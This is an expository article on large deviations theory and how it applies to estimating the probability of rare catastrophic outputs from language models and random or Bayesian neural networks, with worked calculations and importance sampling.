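# Large deviations theory and the rare catastrophic outputs of neural networks

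## What is large deviations theory, and what is random about a network's output?

Large deviations theory is the branch of probability theory that studies events whose probabilities shrink exponentially as some quantity grows. That quantity may be the number of terms in an average, the time a random process runs, or the inverse of the strength of the noise acting on a system. The theory gives the rate at which the probability shrinks and the most likely way for the event to happen. It grew out of a theorem that the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proved in the 1930s; *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018) is an English translation of his paper. Donsker and Varadhan, and independently Freidlin and Wentzell, developed the general theory in the 1960s and 1970s, as Touchette recounts in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008). In Touchette's view, physicists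 had by then been using the same mathematics for about a century whenever they calculated an entropy.

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure fits to data. A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampler draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model therefore has a probability of producing any given answer, including a harmful one.

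Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million. A developer who tries 10,000 queries before release has about a 1% chance of seeing even one harmful answer. If users then send a billion queries, they will receive about a thousand harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) makes the same point about models that answer billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adds that safety training tends to produce this situation, because a freshly trained model often gives undesirable answers and later training pushes them into the tail of the distribution, where testers rarely see them.

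An event of probability p occurs about Lp times in L trials, so a tester needs at least 1/p trials to expect to see it once, and even then has a 37% chance of seeing nothing. Estimating p accurately requires even more trials. Accuracy is usually measured by the relative error, the standard deviation of an estimate divided by the probability being estimated, which for plain sampling is about 1/√(Lp). A relative error of 10% therefore requires 100/p trials, or a hundred million for the one-in-a-million failure. With far fewer than 1/p trials, the estimate is almost always zero, and Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that an estimate of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

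### Four things that may be random

These calculations require a specified set of outputs that count as catastrophic. Wu and Hilton define theirs by a yes-or-no property of the model's output. Dorman and colleagues compute a number from the text, called an observable, and count the text as a rare event if the number falls in a chosen range. Both definitions are narrower than the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic". The motivating case in Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is an AI engineering assistant that might do something disastrous, and nobody has a formula that identifies disastrous actions. In practice a classifier or a human has to judge the outputs instead, so the resulting probability is the probability that the judge labels an output catastrophic.

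A probability also needs a source of randomness, and a network offers four.

| What is random | What stays fixed | What the probability measures |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, drawn from a simple distribution | The architecture | How often an untrained network of this design behaves in a given way |
| The training run: starting weights, order of the data, noise | The architecture, the data and the training procedure | How often this recipe yields a network with a given fault |
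| The input | One trained network | What share of inputs sets off the fault |
| The sampled tokens | One trained network and one prompt | How often the same prompt leads to a harmful answer |

Random weights are the easiest source of randomness to treat mathematically. In *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Saad (2019) drew a network's weights from a Gaussian distribution, altered them slightly (for instance, by deleting some connections), and derived the probability that the altered network's outputs agree with the original's to any given degree. Their analysis leaves out data and training, so the result describes a population of untrained networks and does not directly describe any network a company might release.

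In Wu and Hilton's work, only the input is random. Their models always output the most probable token, so a given input always leads to the same output. Dorman and colleagues instead fix the prompt, so the randomness comes from sampling the tokens. The probability of a whole completion is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

A single failure rate can hide whether failures come from random inputs or random tokens. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while another fails on every prompt with probability one in a million. In ordinary traffic, the two produce the same number of harmful answers on average. But an attacker who finds a bad prompt for the first model can get a harmful answer every time, while an attacker using the second can only keep asking. The models differ in their elicitation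 probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows the behaviour. It is 1 or 0 in the first model, depending on the query, and 10⁻⁶ for every query in the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the spread of elicitation probabilities over queries to forecast how risk grows with deployment. Angell and colleagues criticize safety evaluations for looking for harmful inputs while disregarding the randomness of the output.

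The probability of a catastrophic output also depends on the distribution of inputs. An input that is very rare in ordinary use may become common when circumstances change, especially if people search for it deliberately, as they do with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Wu and Hilton give this as their reason for caring about very small probabilities.

### A text with too many bad tokens

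A small example illustrates most of the theory. Suppose each token of a text is "bad" with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and a text fails if at least 5% of its tokens are bad. A text of 100 tokens has one bad token on average and fails only if it has at least five. Tokens from a real language model depend on one another, but assuming independence makes an exact treatment possible.

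Write n for the number of tokens and s for the threshold, 0.05. Choose any positive number λ and give each text the score exp(λ × (number of bad tokens − sn)). A failing text scores at least 1, and every other text scores more than 0. The average score is therefore at least as large as the probability of failure. Because the tokens are independent, the average factorises into n equal terms, and

P(failure) ≤ exp(−n[λs − Λ(λ)]), where Λ(λ) = ln(0.99 + 0.01e^λ).

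The function Λ is the cumulant generating function of a single token: the logarithm of the average of exp(λX), where X is 1 for a bad token and 0 for a good one. The inequality holds for every positive λ, so the best choice is the one that makes the bracket largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives Λ′(λ) = 0.05, hence e^λ = 5.21 and λ = 1.65. The bracket then equals 0.0825 − 0.0412 = 0.0413. There is also a closed formula, which Touchette (2011), in *A basic introduction to large deviations*, obtains by a different route, from Stirling's approximation to the factorials in the binomial distribution:

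I(s) = s ln(s/α) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − α)).

With α = 0.01 and s = 0.05, this is 0.05 ln 5 + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99), again about 0.0413. The probability of failure for 100 tokens is therefore about exp(−4.13), or 0.016, to leading order, though the omitted prefactor still matters at this length. For 500 tokens it is about 10⁻⁹, and for 1,000 tokens about 10⁻¹⁸.

So far this is only an upper bound, and the true probability could shrink faster. Cramér's argument rules this out by changing the distribution. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of a bad token by e^λ = 5.21, leaves that of a good token alone, and divides both by their sum so that they add up to 1. This raises the chance of a bad token from 0.01 to 0.05. The average is now five bad tokens in a hundred, and 56% of texts fail. If a text's share of bad tokens is close to 5%, its original probability is its tilted probability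 multiplied by roughly exp(−0.0413n). Such texts make up a sizeable part of what the tilted distribution produces, so the original probability of failure cannot be exponentially smaller than exp(−0.0413n). The upper and lower bounds therefore have the same exponential rate, which gives Cramér's theorem: the probability that an average of n independent, identically distributed variables reaches an untypical value s decays like exp(−nI(s)), where I(s) is the largest value of λs − Λ(λ).

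*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) gives another proof of the theorem, which makes it clearer what the number 0.0413 is. The relative entropy of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's. It measures how far Q departs from P. In Yu's proof, the rate is the smallest relative entropy from the original distribution among all distributions whose mean reaches the threshold, and the tilted distribution attains this minimum. Any other distribution R with the same mean as the tilted distribution has a larger relative entropy from the original, and the difference is the relative entropy of R from the tilted distribution. The formula above is the relative entropy of a coin that lands "bad" 5% of the time from one that does so 1% of the time.

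Tilting is a device of the proof, but it also describes the failures themselves. In long texts that fail, the first few tokens look like independent draws, each with a 5% chance of being bad. Probabilists call this the Gibbs conditioning principle. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (Cator and Ferrari, 2025) extends it to variables that are independent but not identically distributed. The result assumes that each variable's distribution has a certain regular shape (log-concave), as yes-or-no variables do, and that a technical condition holds which keeps the randomness of the sum from vanishing.

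Their extension suits text, where some positions are riskier than others. The same value of λ applies at every position, so tilting multiplies the odds of a bad token by the same factor everywhere. With a factor of 5.21, a chance of 0.001 rises to 0.005, and a chance of 0.1 rises to 0.37. Most of the extra bad tokens in a failing text therefore occur where bad tokens were already fairly likely. However, the convergence applies to any fixed number of positions as the text grows, not to the whole text, so 44% of complete 100-token texts from the tilted distribution do not fail.

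### The general principle

The same exponential form appears in many settings beyond averages of independent variables, which is why there is a general theory. A random quantity Aₙ obeys a large deviation principle if the probability that it lies near a value a behaves like exp(−nI(a)) for large n. The function I, called the rate function, is zero at the typical value and positive elsewhere. The multiplier n, called the speed, can count things other than tokens. In the random networks of Li and Saad, it is the width of the layers, or the number of units in each.

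As n grows, −(1/n) ln P converges to I(a). Taking the logarithm and dividing by n removes much of the detail in P. For example, the average of n Gaussian variables, each with mean μ and variance σ², has the exact density √(n/2πσ²) × exp(−n(s − μ)²/2σ²), but the rate function keeps only (s − μ)²/2σ². *Large deviations* (Varadhan, 2008) states the principle more carefully, as an upper bound on the probability of every closed set and a lower bound on the probability of every open set. In both bounds, the lowest value of I in the set determines the exponent.

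The point where I is lowest is called the dominating point, and for long texts it accounts for nearly all of the probability. In the bad-token example, the set runs from 5% to 100%, so the dominating point is 5%. The rate at 6% is 0.0588, which makes a share of 6% about forty million times less probable than a share of 5% in a text of 1,000 tokens. A text that fails will therefore almost always have a share of bad tokens at or just above 5%.

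The deviations are "large" compared with the small fluctuations that the central limit theorem describes with a bell curve. The two theories agree near the zero of a smooth rate function, where the function is approximately a parabola, but they differ further out. In the example, the parabola gives a rate of 0.0808 at the threshold, nearly twice the correct rate. Extending the bell curve to five bad tokens in a hundred would therefore give a probability of exp(−8.08), about 0.0003, instead of 0.016.

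To calculate a rate function, one usually calculates a cumulant generating function first. For a quantity Aₙ that is not an average of independent terms, this function is Λ(λ), the limit of (1/n) ln E[exp(nλAₙ)] as n grows, where E denotes the average. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem states that if this limit exists and is differentiable in λ, a large deviation principle holds, and the rate function I(a) is again the largest value of λa − Λ(λ) over all λ. The operation that turns Λ into I is called the Legendre transform, or in full the Legendre–Fenchel transform. The slope of I at a is the λ at which Λ has slope a. In the example, the slope of I at 5% is 1.65, so near the threshold each further bad token makes a text about 5.21 times less probable. A rate function obtained this way is always convex, with a single valley. Touchette explains that other methods are needed for a rate function with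 two separate valleys, which a system with two distinct typical states may have.

The method also fails entirely for some variables. Cramér's theorem is informative only if exp(λX) has a finite average for some nonzero λ, and this condition is not met when large values of X are not rare enough. Touchette's example is the two-sided Pareto distribution, whose tails fall off as a power of x. Its rate function is zero everywhere because the probabilities shrink more slowly than any exponential. In such cases a single enormous term may account for the whole deviation, rather than a slight excess in every term. Cator and Ferrari call this condensation. These problems do not arise for counts of bad tokens, because each token adds at most one, but they might for a damage score with no upper limit.

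The contraction principle gives the rate function of an effect from that of its cause. If A obeys a large deviation principle and B is a continuous function of A, then B also obeys one, and the rate of an outcome b is the lowest rate among all the values of A that produce it. The probabilities of those values add up, but on an exponential scale the largest one, which has the lowest rate, determines the total.

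The bad-token text illustrates this. We can record the share of bad tokens in each half separately and compare the pairs that average 5%. If all the bad tokens fall in the first half, its share must be 10%, and the rate per token is the mean of I(0.10) and I(0), which is 0.0773. If both halves have 5%, the rate is 0.0413. Over 100 tokens, this makes the lopsided arrangement about 36 times less probable, and a direct count of the ways to place five bad tokens gives nearly the same ratio. A text that fails is therefore most likely to have its bad tokens spread evenly between the halves.

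When a rare failure is caused by a whole history, the most probable such history is the dominant failure path. Varadhan considers a system that slides downhill on a landscape V while weak noise of strength ε pushes it around. A path f has a probability of roughly exp(−H(f)/ε), where H(f) is half the integral over time of |f′(t) + ∇V(f(t))|². H is zero for a path that slides downhill and positive for any path that climbs, so the system stays in its valley for a very long time and, when it does leave, almost always crosses by the lowest pass. Gradient-based training only resembles this system, with the training loss as the landscape. Varadhan writes about dynamical systems in general, and his equation leaves out how the noise in real training varies with the weights and the data.

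### Importance sampling

If tilting makes failures common, one can estimate their original probability by sampling from the tilted distribution and weighting the samples. This method is called importance sampling, and the distribution sampled from is called the proposal. Each sample's importance weight is its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the average weight over all samples, with the weights of non-failing samples set to zero. Its expected value equals the original probability of failure for any proposal that can produce every failing text.

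In the bad-token example, the proposal draws each token with a 5% chance of being bad. A text with exactly five bad tokens among 100 has weight (0.01/0.05)⁵ × (0.99/0.95)⁹⁵, or 0.0161, and a text with six has weight 0.0031. Fewer than half of the samples contribute nothing, and the weights of the rest do not differ wildly. Reaching the same relative error therefore takes roughly 90 times fewer texts than plain sampling. The advantage grows quickly with the text length n, because the number of texts plain sampling needs grows like exp(0.0413n), which is already close to 10¹⁸ at 1,000 tokens.

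*Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* shows that, on the exponential scale, no proposal can beat the tilt that moves the mean exactly to the threshold. The variance of the estimate depends on the average of the squared weights of the failing samples. This average can never be less than the square of the probability, so its exponent is at most twice the rate. The tilt reaches this limit because no failing sample then has a weight above exp(−nI(s)). A smaller λ leaves the mean short of the threshold, a case that *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) treats and calls under-tilting.

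The proposal with no error is the original distribution restricted to the failing texts. Every sample from it would fail, and every weight would equal the probability sought. Nobody can use it, because computing the weights requires knowing that probability. Tilting comes close to this proposal because, by the Gibbs conditioning principle, long failing texts and tilted texts look alike over any few positions.

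When the random variables are not independent, tilting is harder to carry out than to define. In a Markov chain, each step depends on the one before, and Touchette warns that tilting each step's probabilities separately does not reproduce the tilted distribution of the whole sequence. Each step then needs its own normalising constant, which depends on the current state, and the product of these constants distorts the probabilities of whole sequences. The problem is worse in a language model, where each token depends on all the text before it. The correct constant is an average over every possible completion, and Dorman and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is often impossible for long texts. Touchette describes a method that avoids calculating the constant, the Metropolis algorithm. It proposes small random changes to a sample and accepts or rejects each one according to the ratio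 of the tilted probabilities before and after, in which the unknown constant cancels.

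## How do extreme outputs arise in networks with random weights?

Training usually starts from random weights, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. Until the first training step, the network is a random function whose statistics mathematicians can calculate in detail. Several recent theorems give the probability, over draws of the weights, that such a network produces an extremely large output for a fixed input. An untrained network does nothing useful or harmful, so the size of its output is only a simple example of unusual behaviour.

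In a fully connected network, the input passes through one or more hidden layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, sometimes adds a random constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the number of terms in the sum, which keeps the sums about the same size however wide the layers are.

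### The Gaussian limit

Given the values in the last hidden layer, the output is a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Without biases, its variance is proportional to the mean square of the hidden values, which differs between draws of the weights but varies little when the layer is wide. As the widths tend to infinity, the output at one input therefore converges to a Gaussian variable. The outputs at several inputs become jointly Gaussian, which is the defining property of a random function called a Gaussian process.

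At finite width, the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Its tails are heavier than those of the infinite-width limit because rare draws with a large variance contribute many of the largest outputs.

The theorems concern outputs of size y√n, where n is the width and y is a fixed number. On this scale, an untypical hidden layer and untypical output weights both have probabilities that shrink exponentially in n, so neither effect dominates the other. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Gaussian Neural Networks* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi, 2026) also treats "moderate" deviations, where outputs grow with the width but more slowly than √n. For these, the rate function is the squared output divided by twice the typical variance, as in the Gaussian limit.

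### One hidden layer, worked through

Take a network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units, no biases and a single output

f = n^(−1/2) × Σ vᵢ √2 ReLU(zᵢ).

The zᵢ are the hidden units' weighted sums for one fixed input, and the vᵢ are the output weights. All are independent standard Gaussian variables. ReLU halves the mean square of each zᵢ, and the factor √2 compensates for this, so f has variance 1.

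Given the hidden layer, f is Gaussian with variance κ = (2/n) Σ ReLU(zᵢ)². This is an average of n independent terms with mean 1, so Cramér's theorem applies to it. Half the time zᵢ is negative and its term is zero; otherwise the term is 2zᵢ². The cumulant generating function of one term is therefore

Λ(θ) = ln(½ + ½(1 − 4θ)^(−1/2))

for θ below ¼, and infinite from there on. The rate function I(κ) is the largest value of θκ − Λ(θ).

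An output of y√n can come about with many different values of κ. The hidden layer produces a variance near κ with probability about exp(−nI(κ)), and the output weights then reach y√n with probability about exp(−ny²/(2κ)). The total over all κ is dominated by the largest product of the two, so the rate of the output is

R(y) = the minimum over κ of y²/(2κ) + I(κ).

A larger κ lowers the first term and, above 1, raises the second. To find the minimum, write u for (1 − 4θ)^(−1/2). The best θ for a given κ satisfies κ = 2u³/(1 + u), which gives I(κ) = u(u − 1)/2 − ln((1 + u)/2). Macci and colleagues obtain an equivalent formula and note that finding u from κ means solving a cubic equation. The best κ for a given y then satisfies y² = 2κ²θ, and hence

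y² = 2u⁴(u − 1)/(u + 1) and R(y) = u(u − 1) − ln((1 + u)/2).

When y is small, u is close to 1 and R(y) is approximately y²/2 − (5/8)y⁴. The first term is the rate for the Gaussian limit, with κ at its typical value of 1. When y is large, θ approaches its upper limit of ¼ and I(κ) grows like κ/4. The sum y²/(2κ) + κ/4 has its minimum, y/√2, at κ = √2·y. The rate therefore grows linearly with y for large y, rather than quadratically as in the Gaussian limit.

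| y | Best κ | Output weights, y²/(2κ) | Hidden layer, I(κ) | Total rate R(y) | Gaussian limit, y²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.0183 | 0.0008 | 0.0191 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.314 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.95 | 0.909 | 0.524 | 1.433 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 3.35 | 2.62 | 5.98 | 50 |

Extreme outputs thus come from unusually large hidden-layer activations combined with improbable output weights. For small y, nearly all the improbability lies in the output weights. As y grows, the hidden layer's share rises toward one half. The rate approaches y/√2 slowly because of the logarithm. At y = 10, y/√2 is 7.07, while the correct rate is 5.98.

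Exponential tilting describes the hidden units of such a network. In the tilted distribution for y = 1, 57% of the hidden units are active (above zero) instead of 50%, and the active units receive sums about 35% larger than usual. An active unit's output weight averages about 0.67 times zᵢ instead of zero, so units with larger values tend to have larger positive output weights. By the Gibbs conditioning principle, a few units picked from a very wide network with an output of √n would look like independent draws from this distribution, and no single unit would stand out.

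### What a probability of 10⁻¹³⁶ is worth

At width 1,000 and y = 1, the output is √1,000, or 31.6 standard deviations. The rate is 0.3138, so the probability is about exp(−313.8), or 10⁻¹³⁶. The Gaussian limit gives exp(−500), or 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small by a factor of about 10⁸¹. In the most probable version of the event, the hidden layer roughly doubles the variance, so the output weights have to produce a deviation of 22 standard deviations instead of 31.6. Including the prefactor from the usual refinement of Cramér's theorem makes the 10⁻¹³⁶ estimate about 95 times smaller.

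No experiment could test probabilities as small as 10⁻¹³⁶. A program that starts its random number generator from a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, different networks, and almost certainly none of them has an output of 31.6 at the chosen input. If an engineer ever saw such an output, a programming error or a hardware fault would be a far more likely cause than unlucky weights.

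The calculation is more useful for explaining the mechanism and for showing where the Gaussian limit starts to fail. At width 1,000, an output above 6.3 standard deviations is a little more than twice as probable as the limit predicts, and an output above 10 is about a hundred times as probable. This is consistent with the theorem on moderate deviations, which concerns only the leading exponent. At 10 standard deviations, the exponent is 45 for the network and 50 in the Gaussian limit. That is a difference of only a tenth, but lowering an exponent by five raises the probability by a factor of more than a hundred.

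In narrow networks the effect is large enough to observe. With ten hidden units, the probability of an output above √10 (about 3.16) is about 0.5% once the prefactor is included, compared with 0.08% for a Gaussian variable, so a few thousand random networks would be enough to show the difference.

### From one layer to many

The same step repeats at each layer of a deep network. Given the variance of the sums entering one layer, those sums are independent Gaussian variables, so the next layer's variance is again an average of independent terms. Each layer's variance depends on earlier layers only through the previous layer's variance.

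Macci and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem for bounded, continuous activation functions. They assume independent Gaussian weights and biases, a fixed depth and a finite set of inputs. All the hidden widths tend to infinity, and the speed is the width of the layer that grows most slowly. For a single input and L hidden layers, the rate of an output z times the square root of the speed is the minimum over g₁, …, g_L of

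γ₁J(g₁ | g₀) + … + γ_L J(g_L | g_{L−1}) + z²/(2g_L).

Here g₀ is the variance of the first layer's sums, which the input fixes, and J(b | a) is the Cramér rate for a layer to pass on variance b when it receives variance a. The number γ is the limiting ratio of the layer's width to that of the slowest-growing layer. A layer with infinite γ passes on exactly the typical variance and contributes nothing to the deviation. The minimising sequence g₁, …, g_L is a dominant failure path whose steps are layers instead of moments in time. With several inputs, covariance matrices replace the variances, because the same weights act on every input.

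If the activation function never exceeds 1 in size, the mean square of the hidden values cannot exceed 1 either, so the rate of a very large output must grow with the square of its size. The sign function returns only 1 or −1, so the mean square is always exactly 1 and the output at a single input is exactly Gaussian at every width.

ReLU's output has no upper limit. Macci and colleagues covered ReLU for deep networks with a single input, using the fact that doubling the variance entering a ReLU layer doubles the variance leaving it. Without biases, the probability of each layer's change in variance therefore depends only on the ratio between successive variances. In a network with equal widths, the most probable way to reach an extreme output is for every hidden layer to multiply the variance by the same factor. For an output of √1,000 and layers of width 1,000, the probability rises from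 about 10⁻¹³⁶ with one hidden layer to 10⁻¹⁰⁵ with two and 10⁻⁷⁷ with four. With four hidden layers, each multiplies the variance by only 1.49, for a total factor of 4.9. For a very large output y, the rate grows like y raised to the power 2/(L + 1), where L is the number of hidden layers, so depth makes the tails heavier.

*Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (Vogel, 2025) extends the result to any finite set of inputs and to activation functions that grow at most linearly. The speed is again the width of the slowest-growing layer. The rate function has the same form, but Vogel simplified it by working out the most probable output weights for each covariance matrix, so the minimisation is only over covariance matrices.

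Linear growth is the critical case for whether the average that defines Λ(θ) is finite. For a bounded activation function, the average is finite for every θ. For ReLU, which grows linearly, it is finite only when θ is below a limit, which was ¼ in the worked example. For functions that grow faster, it is infinite for every positive θ. The probability of a large deviation then shrinks more slowly than exponentially in the width, and a single unit with an enormous value may account for the deviation. Squared ReLU, max(x, 0)², which some language models use, grows this fast, although Vogel knew of no such activation function in the literature.

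Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, proved a large deviation principle for the entire output function on any closed and bounded set of inputs. This covers questions about a whole region, such as how large the output becomes at its worst point, which results for a finite set of inputs leave out. The activation functions must be Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, as with ReLU. The hidden widths grow at least in proportion to n, which is the speed of the large deviation principle. The rate of a function is the largest rate of its values over all finite sets of inputs. Macci and colleagues also point out a gap in one lemma of Vogel's proof and close it for Lipschitz activations by a different argument. Vogel acknowledges in a later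 version of the paper that an earlier proof did not cover every activation function.

By the contraction principle, the rate for the largest output over a region is then the lowest rate at any single input in it. If the network has no biases and the inputs all have the same length, every input has the same rate. The largest output over the region therefore has the same exponent as the output at a single input, provided that the number of input coordinates stays fixed while the width grows.

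Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Each layer has many such sets, and the values that each set produces across the image form a channel. In *Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026) let the numbers of channels grow in proportion to n and keep the image size, depth and number of images fixed. They assume that the weights are independent Gaussian variables and that the activation and pooling operations are continuous and approximately Lipschitz for large values.

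Under these assumptions the speed is n. The covariance matrices now have an entry for every pair of positions and every pair of images, and each layer adds a term to the rate, multiplied by the ratio of its number of channels to n. The rate of the output is found by adding the usual quadratic term for the output weights and minimising the sum over the covariances. Larger images do not increase the speed, because positions in the same channel share their weights and are not independent. Bassetti and colleagues call dividing the output by √n an artificial step, needed because the unscaled output converges to a Gaussian. They also derive a result for Bayesian posteriors, in which data have changed the distribution of the weights.

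All four theorems assume independent weights. An older theorem, in Faugeras and Maclaurin's *A large deviation principle for networks of rate neurons* (2018), allows correlated Gaussian weights in a recurrent network, where neurons feed back into one another over time. The paper includes correlations because learning in the brain makes connection strengths depend on one another. But the correlations must follow a regular pattern across the network, and the theorem describes the activity of the whole population of neurons, so it is hard to compare with results about a single output.

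### Networks with altered weights

Li and Saad studied a different rare event, in which a random network and its altered copy agree unusually closely. Some of this event's probabilities are large enough to check by simulation. Every output is 1 or −1, and the overlap between the two networks is the share of outputs that agree minus the share that disagree.

One example compares a network that has four layers of 64 units each with a copy in which half of the connections, chosen at random, are deleted and the rest are rescaled. With sign activations in the hidden layers, the typical overlap is 0.047, so the two networks agree on about 52% of their outputs. With ReLU, it is 0.266, or 63% agreement. The rare event is an overlap above 0.5, or agreement on more than three quarters of the outputs, which has a probability of 0.055% for sign networks and 3.8% for ReLU networks. Li and Saad warn that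 their approximation may be slightly biased at such small widths, but the rate functions they calculated closely matched simulations with 100,000 samples.

Li and Saad's method comes from statistical physics and is less rigorous than the later proofs, but it has the same layered structure. One set of equations computes the overlap forward from the input, and a second computes tilting parameters backward from the overlap required at the output. Li and Saad alternate between solving the two sets until the results agree, which gives the most probable sequence of overlaps through the layers.

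The same equations cover other alterations. Deleting each connection with probability p has the same effect as rotating each unit's weight vector by an angle whose sine is √p. Deleting half the connections is therefore equivalent to a 45-degree rotation. Replacing each weight with its sign, while keeping the overall size of the weights the same, is equivalent to a rotation of about 37 degrees.

These results do not transfer directly to the compression of trained networks, where engineers choose which connections to remove. Li and Saad note that trained networks often contain redundant weights, whereas deleting even a small fraction of the weights in a random network reduces the overlap. They attribute the robustness of random ReLU networks partly to the simple functions these networks compute, which depend less on the input as depth increases.

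### An input fixed in advance and an input chosen afterwards

In a trained network, the weights are fixed and the inputs vary. We therefore cannot infer from a probability of 10⁻¹³⁶ over draws of the weights the share of inputs on which a particular network gives a large output. Estimating that share requires separate methods.

The difference can be enormous even without training. Suppose the one-hidden-layer network of width 1,000 takes inputs with 1,000 coordinates, scaled to the same length as before. Let W be the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and v the vector of output weights. An input pointing in the direction of Wᵀv typically gives an output of about √(1,000/2), or 22. At an input fixed in advance, an output that large has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. Yet for nearly every draw of the weights, some input produces it, and anyone who knows the weights can find that input with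 a single matrix multiplication. The theorem for whole regions of inputs does not rule this out, because it assumes that the number of input coordinates stays fixed as the width grows, and here the two are equal.

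## What changes once the network has been trained?

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so theorems about independent weights no longer apply. Mathematicians have extended the theory by conditioning random weights on the training data, by counting the weight vectors that fit the data, and by analyzing the training algorithm. These approaches treat different things as random, and none of the resulting probabilities is the failure rate of a single trained model.

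### Conditioning random weights on data

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. Here the prior is the usual independent Gaussian. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each weight vector by the likelihood of the training labels under that network, then renormalises to give the posterior. With squared error as the loss, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−loss), so the posterior is an exponential tilting of the prior. A draw from the posterior represents a trained network, although engineers rarely train networks by sampling from it.

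Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, derived a rate function for the posterior outputs of wide, fully connected networks. (NNGP stands for "neural network Gaussian process", the infinite-width limit.) They divide the outputs by √n, where n is the width, and multiply the loss by n. Let h be the list of rescaled outputs on a finite set of training and test inputs. Its prior probability is about exp(−n I_prior(h)), and the likelihood is now exp(−n × loss(h)). Both exponents grow in proportion to n, so they add:

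I_post(h) = I_prior(h) + loss(h) − constant,

where the constant makes the lowest value zero. As in the theorems about untrained networks, the prior rate is itself a minimum over the covariance matrix κ that the hidden layers produce, here called the kernel. Finding the most probable trained network therefore means minimising

loss(h) + ½ hᵀκ⁻¹h + I(κ)

over h and κ together. The last two terms are the same costs of improbable output weights and hidden layers as before training.

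The effect appears even when the same ReLU network, with one hidden layer and no biases, is trained on a single input with a rescaled label of 1. For this network, κ is a single number with typical value 1. For a fixed κ the best output is κ/(κ + 1), and the quantity left to minimize is 1/(2(κ + 1)) + I(κ). It is smallest at κ = 1.57, which gives an output of 0.61. A Gaussian process, whose κ stays at 1, gives 0.5. Outputs near 0.61√n are typical under the posterior, although before training an output of at least 0.61√n had a probability of about 10⁻⁶² at width 1,000.

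Papagiannouli and colleagues use the term "feature learning" for this adjustment of the kernel to the data. They prove that the selected kernel differs from the typical untrained one whenever the training labels are not all zero.

Their experiments use networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs. To test the prior rate, they drew ten million networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256. The observed decay rates moved towards the theoretical curve as the width grew. But ten million samples are too few to measure probabilities much below 10⁻⁷, so at width 256 the test covers only rates below about 0.06, the part of the curve closest to typical behaviour.

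For the posterior, they trained on six points of a step function that jumps from 0 to 1, and sampled networks of width 128. At a test input well outside the training range, the rescaled posterior had a mean of 1.936 and a standard deviation of 0.187, and its mode agreed with the theory. Under the ordinary scaling, the mean was 1.879 and the standard deviation 1.977. Dividing 1.977 by √128 gives 0.175, so the rescaling accounts for nearly all of the difference in spread. The only remaining sign of feature learning is a small shift in the prediction. Both means are far from the step function's value of 1 at that input.

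### Why another theorem finds no effect of the data

Bassetti and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion for convolutional networks. In their theorem, the covariance matrix of the outputs has the same rate function under the posterior as under the prior, whatever the training data. They call this a form of "laziness".

The difference comes from the scaling. Bassetti and colleagues do not rescale the outputs or the loss when they condition on the data, and they keep the number of examples fixed. The data then multiply the probability of each covariance by a factor that does not grow with the width, so the factor drops out of the rate function. In the one-input example, this factor is 0.55 for κ = 1 and 0.49 for κ = 2, a negligible difference given that the hidden layer produces κ = 2 with a probability of about 10⁻²⁸ at width 1,000. If the loss is multiplied by n, the factor for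 κ = 2 is instead exp(n/12) times the factor for κ = 1. At the same width, this ratio is about 10³⁶, which more than offsets the low probability of the hidden layer producing κ = 2.

An earlier paper, *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024), confirms that the architecture does not cause the difference between the two scalings. It applied both to the same network, which had no activation functions. Under the ordinary scaling, the data did not change the rate function of the hidden-layer matrices, but under the other scaling, the rate function depended on the training inputs and labels.

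Multiplying the loss by n amounts to assuming that the label noise has variance proportional to 1/n, so the data become more informative as the network widens. If the noise and the number of examples are instead fixed, the data provide only a finite amount of information to offset a prior that becomes ever more concentrated. Neither assumption is obviously right for a real network, which has one width and one data set.

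Fitting the data makes enormous outputs at the training inputs much rarer, even though the rate for the hidden layers' covariance stays the same. At a training input, an output of z√n misses any fixed label by roughly z√n. With label noise of variance 1, the ordinary likelihood multiplies the probability of such an output by about exp(−nz²/2).

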